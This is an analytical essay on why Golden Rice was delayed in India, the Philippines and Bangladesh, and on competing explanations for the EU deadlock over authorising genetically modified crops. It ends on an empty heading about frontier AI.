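A rice plant makes beta-carotene in its leaves, but the process is switched off in the grain. Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg restarted it with two added genes, one from the daffodil and one from a bacterium. The daffodil enzyme makes a colourless precursor, the bacterial enzyme turns it into a red pigment, and the plant's own enzymes convert the pigment into beta-carotene. The Rockefeller Foundation and the EU's research programme helped pay for the work.

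The 1999 prototype contained 1.6 micrograms (µg) of beta-carotene per gram of rice. In 2005, scientists at Syngenta replaced the daffodil gene with one from maize, and their best lines reached about 35 µg. The developers had several events of this "Golden Rice 2" to choose from. They first bred GR2R into Asian varieties, then dropped it for GR2E, which they later submitted for approval. *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (Olvera, 2026) reports that GR2E averaged 6.3 µg in two field studies from the Philippines and Bangladesh.

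The amount of rice a child would need depends on that content and on how many micrograms of beta-carotene the body uses to make one of vitamin A. The usual assumption for food is 12. A small trial with adults found that 3.8 was enough with Golden Rice. For a toddler's recommended 400 µg of vitamin A a day, the calculation is:

Prototype: 400 × 12 ÷ 1.6 = 3,000 g of uncooked rice
GR2E: 400 × 3.8 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 240 g of uncooked rice

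A toddler would not eat 240 g of Golden Rice, but half that amount would supply half the vitamin A, and most children get some from other food. Storage and cooking destroy part of the beta-carotene, which reduces the benefit. A trial found that Chinese children converted beta-carotene to vitamin A even better than adults did, but the journal retracted the paper in 2015 because the researchers had broken ethical rules.

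### What Wesseler and Zilberman calculated

Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, an economist at Berkeley, asked why India had not introduced Golden Rice, which promised large health benefits at little cost. They used the real-option method to work out how much harm the Indian government must have feared for waiting to make sense.

In their model, the government knows the net benefit of the rice, N, which is its health benefits minus the cost of promoting the rice and maintaining the seed. It also fears an additional cost, G, which could be environmental damage, lost votes or anything else that makes approval unattractive. Wesseler and Zilberman call this the "perceived cost", because nobody can observe it directly. If the government waits, it will eventually learn whether the fear was justified. With probability q, the fear proves unfounded and the government introduces the rice at that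 point. Otherwise it never does. The two choices are worth:

Introduce now: N − G
Wait: q × N × h ÷ (μ + h)

Here h is the rate at which the answer arrives, so the average wait is 1/h years, and μ is the discount rate. Waiting makes sense only if G is larger than the value at which the two choices are equal:

G* = N × [1 − q × h ÷ (μ + h)]

For India, the two economists started from a 2008 study by Stein and colleagues. It measured the benefits in disability-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. They valued each at US$500 and assumed an average wait of ten years, an even chance that the fear was unfounded and a discount rate of about 3%:

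N = 5.567 million life years × $500 − $20 million in costs ≈ $2,764 million
G* = $2,764 million × [1 − 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.1296] ≈ $1,697 million

Spread over ten years with interest, this is about $199 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman call the result a measure of the opposition's economic power. They also calculated that India lost 1.425 million life years by introducing the rice in 2012 instead of 2002. That figure discounts future health at 3% a year. Without discounting, the loss is 2.041 million life years, or about 204,000 for each year of delay.

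Some of these assumptions are cautious. The 204,000 life years are about 9% of the 2.3 million that India lost each year to vitamin A deficiency, and $500 is a low value for a year of healthy life. In a more optimistic scenario, the perceived cost would have to be about $1,360 million a year.

The $199 million a year is the gap between what India should have done according to the model and what it did, not a measurement of anything the opposition did. Any obstacle the model leaves out is therefore counted as part of the opposition's power. The threshold also depends heavily on the even chance that the fear was unfounded. With a fixed ten-year delay and no uncertainty, the same benefits give a threshold of $707 million instead of $1,697 million.

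The biggest omission is how far the crop had been developed. The model assumes India could have introduced the rice in 2002, three years after the prototype and three years before Golden Rice 2 existed.

### Was there a crop to approve?

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover studied the rice in the Philippines and concluded that its main problem was how it performed in the field. According to Sapiens' *Will GMOs Put an End to Hunger?*, Stone said that researchers had not managed to produce a Golden Rice that grew well under local conditions. The rice institute itself reported in 2014 that GR2R had yielded less than comparable local varieties in test plots. Farmers had little reason to plant it, since they would lose yield while the health benefit went to the people who ate it.

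An Indian team later found a likely cause. When they bred GR2R into the popular variety Swarna, the plants were stunted and produced little grain, because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own growth genes. GR2E does not have this defect. The developers did not apply for approval of GR2E in the Philippines and Bangladesh until 2017, so no authority had a finished application for it during the decade the Indian estimate covers.

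Activists interfered with the research and destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013. Genetic Literacy Project's *Activists played 'no role' in delaying Golden Rice?* (2016) disputes the view that they had no part in the delay. But the loss of one plot does not explain the low yields in the others.

In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) defended the 2002 date, saying that it reflected what experienced rice breeders and genetic engineers had expected at the time, and that regulation had then slowed the work. Because authorities approve each event separately, at great cost, developers choose one event early and breed it into local varieties one after another. With lighter rules, they could have tested many events side by side and discarded the bad ones sooner.

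This is a good argument because it means that low yields and regulation are not competing explanations. A project that could afford to develop several events would have lost less time on GR2R. But the argument does not establish 2002 as the date. The prototype had too little beta-carotene to help much, and even under a different law, the maize gene could not have been added to rice until someone thought of using it. Breeders' expectations in 2000 are also weak evidence of what they would have achieved.

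The next table repeats the Indian count with other dates, using the undiscounted figure of 204,000 life years per year. A start in 2007 allows two years of breeding after Golden Rice 2, and a start in 2019 allows two years for a decision on the 2017 applications. The half-uptake columns assume half as many people eat the rice.

| Rice available from | Lost by end of 2011 | At half the uptake | Lost by end of 2025 | At half the uptake |
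|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2.04 million | 1.02 million | 4.90 million | 2.45 million |
| 2007 | 1.02 million | 0.51 million | 3.88 million | 1.94 million |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 1.43 million | 0.71 million |

Changing the start date alone can reduce the estimated loss in the original decade from two million life years to none. Even the figures for 2019 are probably too high, because vitamin A deficiency now does less harm than in the years Stein and colleagues studied. If the harm has halved, the lowest figure falls to about 360,000 life years, which would still be a serious loss when the crop costs so little to introduce.

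Uptake is hard to predict because nobody has sold the rice on a large scale and it is visibly yellow, which rice traders may treat as a flaw. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey of 333 Filipino adults. Their willingness to eat the rice depended most on reliable information and on whether they expected to find it in shops, but survey answers are weak evidence of what people will buy.

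### From life years to a count of deaths

*Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, soon cited the Indian figure without its assumptions and described the losses as "real deaths". The political scientist Bjørn Lomborg had already made a much larger claim in Project Syndicate, that eight million children died during the delay. Over the 12 years or so he had in mind, that is about 670,000 deaths a year, roughly the number researchers then attributed to vitamin A deficiency worldwide. His figure is therefore correct only if Golden Rice would have prevented all of those deaths, including those in countries where people eat little rice.

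The researcher Abi Olvera made a far more careful estimate. She calculates that the campaign against Golden Rice led to the deaths of about 106,000 children in eleven countries between 2006 and 2024, with a range of 71,000–141,000. She also attributes 210,000–425,000 cases of childhood blindness and the loss of 7–12 million years of healthy life to the campaign. She uses the beta-carotene content measured in field-grown GR2E rice instead of the much higher content of the best early lines. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) called the calculations conservative and left the word "estimate" out of its headline.

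The range reflects doubt about how much vitamin A reduces child mortality. Olvera uses an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which reads the trials as showing a reduction of 12–24%. Such estimates depend heavily on DEVTA, a trial of about a million young children in northern India. It found deaths only 4% lower among those who received vitamin A capsules, a difference that could be due to chance, so analysts who give the trial more weight estimate a smaller effect. DEVTA is especially relevant to Golden Rice because India has more vitamin A-deficient children than any other country where the rice might be sold.

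Critics also object that deaths from vitamin A deficiency have fallen too far for Olvera's total to be right. Spread evenly over 19 years, the total is about 5,600 deaths a year, a plausible 4% or so of the 126,000 deaths implied for 2013. But the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates deaths by cause for every country, put the worldwide figure for 2021 at around 17,000. To prevent 5,600 deaths that year, Golden Rice would have had to prevent about a third of the worldwide total in only eleven countries. The 2013 and 2021 figures come from different methods, so the fall between them is partly real and partly due to differences in definition. Olvera's average may be reasonable for the early years and is probably too high for recent ones.

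Her start date raises the same problem as Wesseler and Zilberman's. In 2006 the developers had only just created Golden Rice 2, and GR2E was 11 years away from its first application. If the count runs from 2019 instead, her own annual average gives:

5,600 × 6 years ≈ 34,000 deaths

She also attributes the whole delay to a campaign led by Greenpeace, including the years the developers lost to a defective event. An estimate in the low tens of thousands is easier to defend than 106,000, although it too assumes that governments would have approved the rice quickly and that families would have bought it.

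### Approval and revocation in the Philippines

By 2018, regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had found GR2E safe to eat. The Philippines approved it for eating in December 2019 and for planting in July 2021, becoming the first country to allow farmers to grow it.

Opponents including MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, and Greenpeace Southeast Asia petitioned the Supreme Court on 17 October 2022, according to Bautista in the Philippine Daily Inquirer. They asked for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment, against both Golden Rice and a Bt eggplant. The court issued the writ in April 2023, as The Philippine Star's *SC issues writ vs GMO golden rice, eggplant* (2023) reported, and the case went to the Court of Appeals.

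On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both crops. It found that "conflicting scientific views" created potentially grave threats to people and the environment, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The ban would last until the government agencies submitted proof of safety and showed they had met all legal requirements. In August the court deleted one item of its order because that item might have violated the right to due process, but upheld the rest (Inquirer).

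The Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024) traces the ruling to Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that principle, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The criticism is persuasive because the principle applies only where there is a threat, and the court inferred one from disagreement among experts. Almost any new crop would fail such a test, just as it would have failed to meet seven European governments' demand in 1999 for proof of no harm.

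The developer, the government's Philippine Rice Research Institute, appealed to the Supreme Court (PhilRice). The court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force, according to a US Department of Agriculture report of 1 December 2025 cited in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, from June 2026, mentions "Supreme Court rulings" on the two crops but does not give their dates or contents. The phrase may refer to the writ of 2023. Olvera wrote in 2026 that no country was growing Golden Rice commercially.

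The Philippines still allows other modified crops. It has approved 225 events for food, feed, processing or planting, and its farmers grow modified maize on 741,000 hectares. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the country approved another modified rice, HIZ039, which contains extra iron and zinc. According to the developers, it could supply 30–50% of the iron and zinc that young children and pregnant or breastfeeding women need. It still has to go through variety registration and nutritional tests. MASIPAG has called for a halt to planting, arguing that safety checks are weak, that the rice threatens traditional seeds, and that it is a technical answer to poverty. Opponents of Golden Rice made much the same arguments.

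This pattern does not fit the definition of gridlock, because the Philippine regulators did decide, and the same system later approved a similar crop. The obstacle to Golden Rice is a court order against one permit. The harm from that order is easier to establish than the harm from the earlier delays, because the seed existed and farmers could legally plant it until April 2024.

Bangladesh comes closer to gridlock. In late 2017, its rice research institute applied for permission to grow GR2E, and in early 2019 the agriculture minister said that release was near. Farmers were still not growing it in 2026. The country approved a Bt eggplant in 2013, so it has no general objection to modified food crops. The delay counts as gridlock if officials were avoiding a decision rather than waiting for missing data.

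### Greenpeace's case

Greenpeace argues that Golden Rice is the wrong solution to a problem of poverty and poor diets. In a 2005 report quoted by Wesseler and Zilberman, it said that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kg of the rice a day, that cheaper remedies existed, and that the project was an industry ploy to help introduce other modified crops. In 2012 it warned that the rice could "exacerbate malnutrition" if introduced on a large scale, by encouraging people to rely on a single staple instead of a varied diet. When the Philippine court revoked the permit, Greenpeace campaigner Wilhelmina Pelegrina said that modified crops "have never been proven safe" and had held back ecological farming in which farmers control their own seed.

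The 3 kg figure was about right for the prototype, as the calculation above shows, but not for the rice that regulators later approved. It was also calculated as if children would get no vitamin A from anything else. The evidence better supports the argument about cheaper remedies. According to Sapiens, vitamin A deficiency among Philippine preschool children fell from 40% to 15% without Golden Rice. But capsules and fortified foods have to reach each child repeatedly, whereas farmers can replant Golden Rice from saved seed that keeps the trait. In Stein's study, Golden Rice in India cost an estimated $3.10–19.40 per year of healthy life saved, less than the alternatives. Supporters can also fairly reply that a country can use Golden Rice alongside the other remedies.

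The worry about seed control hardly applies to Golden Rice, because its inventors license it free of charge to small farmers, who may save and replant the seed. The claim that Golden Rice would make other modified crops easier to introduce is plausible, and Wesseler and Zilberman take it seriously. If someone believes the other crops are dangerous, it makes sense to oppose the one with the most appealing purpose. Greenpeace would then have a reason to oppose Golden Rice even if it were harmless and useful.

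Greenpeace denies that its actions kept the rice off the market, as Stone and Glover note in The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe*. The field results support the denial for the years before 2017. The denial does not hold after the 2024 ruling, since Greenpeace was one of the petitioners and called the decision "a monumental win".

### What the EU had to do with it

The EU had no direct part in the delay. India, Bangladesh and the Philippines each decide what their own farmers may plant, and an EU authorisation would only have allowed traders to sell the rice in Europe. Even if someone had applied to the EU and waited 20 years for an answer, the wait would not have made it illegal for Indian farmers to plant the rice. The safety evaluations that the rice institute cites come from Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, not from EFSA.

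One possible route is the Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003, which lets a country refuse to import a modified organism when the science on its risks is uncertain. The EU had pushed for that clause against the United States and other grain exporters. In a 2019 book on Golden Rice, the science writer Ed Regis lays most of the blame on regulation, though he also describes Greenpeace's "practically endless stream of press releases" (quoted in The NESS, 2019). A press report on his investigation, quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *Millions of lives would not have been lost to malnutrition*, refers to "stifling international regulations".

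The protocol allows its members to refuse a crop but does not require them to, and they have decided very differently. India blocked a Bt eggplant in 2010, and Bangladesh approved one three years later, although both had joined the protocol. The Philippines, whose biosafety rules refer to the protocol, went on approving modified crops. The protocol may have added paperwork and given opponents a legal argument, but it can't explain why one member approves a crop and another does not.

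India's rules on modified organisms date from 1989, a year before the EU's first directive on their release, so India did not copy its approval system from Europe. The Philippines set up its biosafety committee in 1990, the same year as the directive. On one point, the Philippine court was stricter than the EU's judges, who rejected general uncertainty as grounds for an emergency ban in the Fidenato case.

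European influence is better documented in Africa. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues in *Starved for Science* (2008) that African governments adopted European-style rules because of European campaign groups, dependence on exports to Europe, and aid programmes that helped them draft biosafety laws. In 2002, Zambia refused American maize as food aid during a hunger crisis, partly because it feared that modified grain would contaminate its crops and drive away European customers. Kenya banned imports of modified food in November 2012, weeks after Séralini published his rat study, and lifted the ban only in 2022. Neither decision was about Golden Rice, which its developers intended mainly for Asia.

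Fear of losing exports could have mattered in India, which sells basmati rice to Europe. Indian rice exporters opposed field trials of modified rice after American growers were shut out of European shops in 2006 over traces of LL601, a genetically modified variety. Banning Golden Rice only in the basmati regions would have reduced the risk to exports. Fear of losing exports is a much weaker explanation for the Philippines, which imports a lot of rice and exports hardly any.

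Greenpeace International is based in Amsterdam and raises much of its income in Europe, so European donors probably helped to pay for the campaign. Wesseler and Zilberman cite an argument that donations keep the opposition going, but they concede that nobody has properly studied the opposition's incentives in India. Their 2016 reply blames "heavy domestic opposition" there. Foreign money can pay for lawyers and leaflets, but Filipino farmers and scientists also brought the Philippine case in their own names, and a Philippine court decided it. Gifts from private citizens in Europe are also not EU policy, and the EU had helped to fund the invention of the rice.

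## Competing explanations for the deadlock

Scholars have proposed six main explanations for why European governments keep withholding support from genetically modified crops: food scares, environmental campaigns, supermarkets, economic interests, voting rules and national habits of judging risk. Most authors combine several. Each explanation implies a testable prediction, and comparisons across countries and products show that several of the explanations cannot account for the deadlock alone.

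### Food scares and distrust

In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that a fatal brain disease in people was probably linked to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). Shipments of genetically modified American soybeans began reaching Europe that autumn. The social psychologist George Gaskell thinks people connected the two events. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000), he suggests that BSE and other scares had made Europeans wary of food risks, and that the lack of labels denied them a choice. Ministers then had to answer to worried voters.

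Gaskell's evidence comes from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, which questioned 16,082 people in 1999. They judged whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. He counted people as opponents of a use if they gave an unfavourable answer to all four questions. Opponents of modified food rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999, while only 13% opposed modified medicines in 1999. These percentages exclude people who gave incomplete answers or an unusual combination of answers. As a share of the whole sample, opponents of modified food rose only from 20% to 24%.

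Opposition to modified food persisted as trust in regulators returned, which counts against the explanation that distrust kept it alive. Nanowerk's *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010), a summary of a later survey, reports that an index of trust in national governments as regulators of biotechnology had risen by 23 points since 2005. Support for modified food had meanwhile fallen to 27%, continuing an uneven decline since 1996.

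The voting pattern across countries does not fit the BSE explanation either. Britain had by far the most infected cattle but usually voted for approval, while Austria, which found its first case only in 2001, never voted for approval. Food scares may help explain why opposition grew in the late 1990s, but not which governments acted on it or why it lasted.

### What the surveys have found since

Eurobarometer has changed its questions several times, so its results do not form one continuous series:

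| Year | What the survey measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Opponents of modified food, among people with a clear position | 39% |
| 1999 | The same | 53% |
| 2010 | Support for modified food | 27% |
| 2010 | Worry about modified food, asked about separately | 66% |
| 2019 | Modified ingredients chosen from a list as a main concern | 27% |
| 2022 | The same | 26% |
| 2025 | The same | 25% |

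Opinion improved for a time between 1999 and 2010. Scoop's *Research shows Euros more optimistic about biotech* (2003) reports that support for genetically modified food rose in most EU countries in 2002, though not to a majority. Pincock's *More Europeans back biotech* reports that the next survey found more enthusiasm for medical and industrial biotechnology but continued opposition to modified food.

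The apparent fall in concern from 66% to 27% is mostly due to a change in the survey question. In 2010 people said how much each possible risk worried them. Since 2019 they have picked their main concerns from the topics they have heard of, so someone worried about modified food may leave it out if pesticides and food poisoning worry them more. ISAAA's *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* (2019), from a group that promotes biotechnology, took the lower figure as proof of indifference. GMWatch's *GMO lobbyists think EU concerns about GMOs have gone away* replied that people worry less because shops hardly sell modified food. The figure supports neither interpretation, since someone who ranks pesticides higher may still refuse to eat modified food.

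The later surveys are comparable with each other, and they show very little change. Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2022) found that 56% of people had heard of modified ingredients in food, and Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025) put this at 59%. Dividing the share who were concerned by the share who had heard of the topic gives a rough measure of concern among people who know about it:

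2022: 26% ÷ 56% ≈ 46%
2025: 25% ÷ 59% ≈ 42%

The same calculation for 2025 gives 58% for pesticide residues and 24% for new techniques such as gene editing. Modified food is therefore a middling concern for the EU as a whole, though in Bulgaria it ranked first, at 43%. Trust is high, with 69% of people trusting EU institutions on food risks and 84% trusting scientists at public institutions. But these surveys did not measure support for modified food, so they cannot show whether it is still at the 27% recorded in 2010.

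### Campaigners and supermarkets

Environmental groups were campaigning before approvals stopped. In 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. The sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro argue in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) that European activists succeeded largely because they pressured supermarkets. A few large chains competed for the same customers, and each feared for its brand.

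If campaigns drive policy, politicians should become more hostile to modified crops when campaigners are more active. *The rise and fall of GMOs in politics*, a study of 265 election manifestos from seven Western European countries between 1990 and 2020, found that mainstream parties were more likely to mention modified organisms, and to criticise them, when opposition movements were mobilising strongly. The correlation doesn't prove that the campaigns changed the parties' minds, because a food scare could have prompted both the campaigns and the criticism. It also doesn't explain why governments kept withholding their votes in years when hardly anyone was protesting.

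Supermarkets' behaviour is a separate explanation. Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and Jos Bijman argued in *Who is driving biotechnology acceptance?* (2003) that food companies, more than shoppers, had kept modified food out of European shops. From 1996 two British chains sold a clearly labelled paste made from modified tomatoes, which was cheaper than ordinary paste, and customers bought about 1.8 million tins. Then a small chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace promised to remove modified ingredients from its products. Gaskell reports that the other chains followed mainly to protect their competitive position rather than out of concern about safety. In his focus groups, people took the withdrawal as proof that they had been right to worry.

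Most of the big chains withdrew modified products in 1999, after approvals had already stopped, so the withdrawal cannot have started the moratorium. It probably made the moratorium harder to end. Food companies with no modified products to sell had little reason to lobby for approvals, and ministers who voted for an approval could not expect shoppers' support.

If this explanation is right, products without a label should escape the resistance. Livestock feed fits, because EU law requires a label on food with modified ingredients but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate modified feed. By the same reasoning, MON810 and maize 1507 grown in Europe for feed should escape it too, but the EU has left both undecided. Britain also fits poorly, since its retailers led the withdrawal while its government voted for nearly every draft.

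In the United States, regulators had approved Monsanto's insect-resistant potatoes, but the company gave them up in 2001 after big fast-food and snack companies refused to buy them. Buyers can make an approval commercially worthless, but that does not explain why a regulator would fail to approve a crop.

### Farmers and pesticide makers

Economists have looked for groups in Europe that gained from the restrictions. In *Trade, Standards, and the Political Economy of Genetically Modified Food* (2004), Kym Anderson, Richard Damania and Lee Ann Jackson modelled farmers lobbying over standards. Large American farms gain more from modified crops than small European ones do. If both adopt the crops, European farmers fall behind, so they may do better by rejecting the technology and using public worries to justify keeping out American produce. The economists supported this argument with simulations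 of world trade.

In *The Political Economy of Agricultural Biotechnology Policies* (2009), Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman attribute part of the deadlock to the pesticide industry's interests. Insect-resistant crops replace insecticide, and crops that tolerate one cheap weedkiller reduce sales of others. European companies were strong in pesticides while American companies led in modified seed, so Europe's chemical industry had less reason to fight for approvals.

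If these theories are right, governments should favour crops from European developers and oppose insect-resistant crops the most. Smart and colleagues found no sign of either pattern in their regression of the votes. The companies' interests have also changed a great deal. Bayer, BASF and Syngenta all developed modified crops, and MON810 came under German ownership when Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, but governments did not start voting for it.

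The EU's trade policy also counts against the theory. A government that wanted to protect its farmers would block imports and could safely allow cultivation, but the EU has done the reverse since 2004. Soy is a poor test, because Europe grows little of it and livestock farmers need cheap feed. Maize is a better test, because European farmers grow it on a large scale. The EU authorises imports of modified maize too. Protection is a more plausible motive during the moratorium, when new events could not enter the EU at all. The WTO panel found no breach of the rules against disguised protection, but for technical reasons that finding does not settle the question.

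### What moved ministers' votes

Mühlböck and Tosun (2018), in *Responsiveness to Different National Interests*, tested several of these explanations together, using every authorisation request that ministers voted on in the Council between 2004 and 2014. These votes are unusually informative because ministers pass most EU laws almost unanimously. Smart and colleagues had shown that a state's identity predicts its votes. Mühlböck and Tosun examined which features of the state explain this, and found that public opinion, party politics and economic interests all had a significant influence.

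Ministers from countries where people worried more about modified organisms were less likely to vote for them. Ministers from green parties were more likely to vote against. For ministers from agrarian parties, the vote depended on how farming was organised in their country. Austria, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Luxembourg opposed every request, and Finland supported every one. Other countries changed their positions. Mühlböck and Tosun cite France as an example of gradually changing opinion and Ireland as an example of a change of government.

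*Government responsiveness in the European Union* (Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil, 2017) found that governments respond to public opinion at home when they vote on EU legislation in general, so this influence is not specific to genetically modified crops.

Opinion still leaves a lot unexplained. The next table sets Gaskell's 1999 figures for opponents of modified food beside the share of drafts that each government supported in the first committee from late 2003 to 2014:

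| Country | Opponents, 1999 | Drafts supported |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 81% | 2% |
| Austria | 70% | 0% |
| Luxembourg | 70% | 0% |
| France | 65% | 16% |
| Denmark | 65% | 62% |
| Britain | 53% | 93% |
| Germany | 51% | 41% |
| Italy | 51% | 8% |

The governments of the three most hostile publics almost never voted in favour. Italians and Britons held similar views, but their governments voted in nearly opposite ways. The survey predates the votes, so some of the mismatch may reflect later changes in opinion.

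Policy can also shape opinion. Nanowerk notes that support tends to be low in the older member states that ban modified crops and high in countries that grow them. People may take a ban as a sign of danger, or get used to a crop their neighbours plant. In Spain, however, opinion and policy moved in opposite directions. GMWatch's *Eurobarometer* reports that Spanish support for modified food fell by 20% in the five years to 2010, yet Spain voted in favour more reliably over the same period.

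Mühlböck and Tosun regard abstention as a soft form of approval, because it helps prevent a rejection and the Commission then authorises the crop. That is correct for imports, but the Commission has not gone on to authorise crops for cultivation, so abstaining in those cases helps keep the application undecided.

### Voting rules and the American comparison

The political scientist Mark Pollack and the lawyer Gregory Shaffer stress the role of institutions in *When Cooperation Fails* (2009). EU decisions pass through many veto points, bodies or groups of governments that can stop a change, so an existing policy is hard to alter whether it is strict or lax. In the United States, federal agencies can approve a crop under existing laws, and opponents who want stricter rules have to persuade Congress. The EU and the United States therefore each tend to keep the policy they started with. Eriksson,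 Sagi and colleagues (2019) also name the repeated lack of a qualified majority as a main reason so few crops are authorised for cultivation.

American and European regulators rely on much the same science, and EFSA usually agrees with its American counterparts that a crop is safe. Americans also have doubts about modified food, and 49% said in a 2018 Pew Research Center survey that foods with modified ingredients were worse for health than other foods. But no elected politician in the United States has to vote on each new crop, and farmers there grow modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soybean land. The comparison supports Pollack and Shaffer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rules, because the United States also has larger farms and was growing modified crops before the public debate began.

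Veto points alone do not seem enough to cause a deadlock, because votes under the same rules in other policy areas rarely end in "no opinion". A committee of member states also votes on the Commission's drafts for new medicines, and it routinely passes them, including those for medicines made with modified organisms. Diabetics in Europe have used insulin from modified bacteria since the 1980s. Gaskell's surveys suggest that modified medicines met less resistance because people saw a clear benefit in them and so tolerated the risks, but saw no benefit in modified food.

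Glyphosate, the herbicide that many modified crops tolerate, is a closer comparison. *The Deadlock in European GM Crop Authorisations* (Mampuys, 2020) calls it a similar case with a different outcome. More than a million people signed a petition against glyphosate, but in November 2017, 18 governments representing just over 65% of the EU's population voted to renew its approval for five years. Germany, which had abstained before, decided the result by voting in favour. In 2023 the governments again failed to reach a majority, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. A qualified majority is therefore possible even for a very controversial product, and the Commission can still act when governments don't reach one. The voting rules also cannot explain why the Commission uses this power for imported crops but not for cultivation.

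Mampuys, who worked for the Dutch government's advisory body on genetic modification, considers the deadlock a political conflict that politicians avoid by treating it as scientific. More safety studies cannot resolve it if the governments disagree about something other than safety. This is consistent with the compulsory rat studies, which did not change any votes.

England is an imperfect test of what happens when the EU's veto points disappear. In March 2023, after leaving the EU, Britain passed a law on "precision-bred" organisms, which are plants and animals whose genetic changes could also have arisen through traditional breeding. The new rules for plants took effect in England in November 2025, 32 months before the EU's law on gene-edited plants will apply. Scotland and Wales kept the old system. England also kept the old authorisation procedure for crops with genes from unrelated species,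 and it had authorised none of them for commercial growing by the time the new rules took effect. Leaving the EU sped up one reform but did not bring back the crops at the centre of the deadlock, though companies may not think a market as small as England is worth an application.

### National traditions and the precautionary principle

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, compares Britain, Germany and the United States in *Designs on Nature* (2005). She argues that each country has its own settled way of deciding which knowledge to trust in public life. American regulators asked whether the products of biotechnology were safe, while British debate centred on the process of genetic modification and German debate on the wider state and industry programme behind it. Safety data that satisfied officials in one country could therefore fail to address the main concern in another.

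David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) describes how American rules on health and environmental risks were often stricter than European ones until about 1990, while many new European rules since then have been stricter. He attributes the shift to public pressure, the preferences of those in power, and new criteria for deciding under uncertainty. If Europe's caution is that recent, an old tradition cannot be its main cause.

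If a cautious culture explained Europe's position on modified crops, Europe should regulate most other risks more strictly than the United States does. James Hammitt and colleagues tested this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They drew 100 risks at random from a list of almost 3,000 and compared how strictly each side had regulated them between 1970 and 2004. They found no significant difference on average, and only a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990. Modified crops are therefore an exception that needs its own explanation. National traditions better explain the differences within Europe, such as those between Austria and Finland, but it is hard to predict a country's votes from its traditions.

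Explaining the deadlock by the precautionary principle raises the same difficulty. The principle underlies EU law on pesticides, industrial chemicals and novel foods, and the EU approves products in all three fields. In May 2021, for example, member states backed dried yellow mealworms as food in a different section of the same Standing Committee that votes on modified crops. The principle also applies to both imports and cultivation of modified crops, so it cannot by itself explain why the EU authorises imports but leaves cultivation undecided.

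The precautionary principle has some effect, because it puts the burden of proof on the applicant and gives governments a respectable legal reason to object when their real concern may be voters. But governments can block a majority without it. A minister can abstain because the coalition at home has no agreed position, and the rules do not require any further justification.

### How the explanations fit the facts

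The table marks whether each explanation, taken alone, would have predicted each fact. "Producers" means the protection of farmers and pesticide makers. The marks are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Fact | Distrust | Campaigns | Retailers | Producers | Voting rules | Traditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals stopped in 1998 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Votes barely changed as trust recovered | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
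| Feed imports approved, cultivation undecided | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Modified medicines accepted | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Britain voted for, Austria against | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| US approvals continued despite public doubts | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU law on gene-edited plants passed | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |

The best explanation combines public unease with voting rules that produce "no opinion" when governments are divided. The rules do little harm in medicine approvals, where few people object. In the United States, where politicians do not vote on each crop, public doubts have not stopped approvals. These comparisons make it fairly certain that the European deadlock needed both public unease and the voting rules.

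Campaigners and supermarkets probably turned the unease into a lasting political risk for ministers, but they acted within the same few years, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Livestock farmers' need for feed is the most likely reason the Commission authorises imports but leaves cultivation undecided. Public opinion alone is unlikely to have produced this split, since Gaskell's survey found that Europeans in 1999 were neutral about modified crops and opposed to modified food.

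The gene-editing law also fits this combination better than the table suggests. In the 2010 survey, 55% of Europeans supported apples modified only with genes from apples or plants that can cross with them, while 33% supported apples with genes from other species. Lawmakers relaxed the rules for the kind of change that people minded less. But they did not follow opinion on labelling. In a 2025 poll reported in *Survey*, from Ohne Gentechnik, a German association of GMO-free food producers, nearly 80% of Germans wanted their agriculture minister to defend compulsory labels on gene-edited food, but the law dropped those labels for most such plants.

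Producer protection is weak as the main explanation for the deadlock since 2004 and somewhat better for the moratorium. It may explain why European industry did not push harder for approvals in the 1990s, but governments kept withholding their votes after European companies had become major owners of modified crops.

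## Which parts of such an approval system exist for frontier AI

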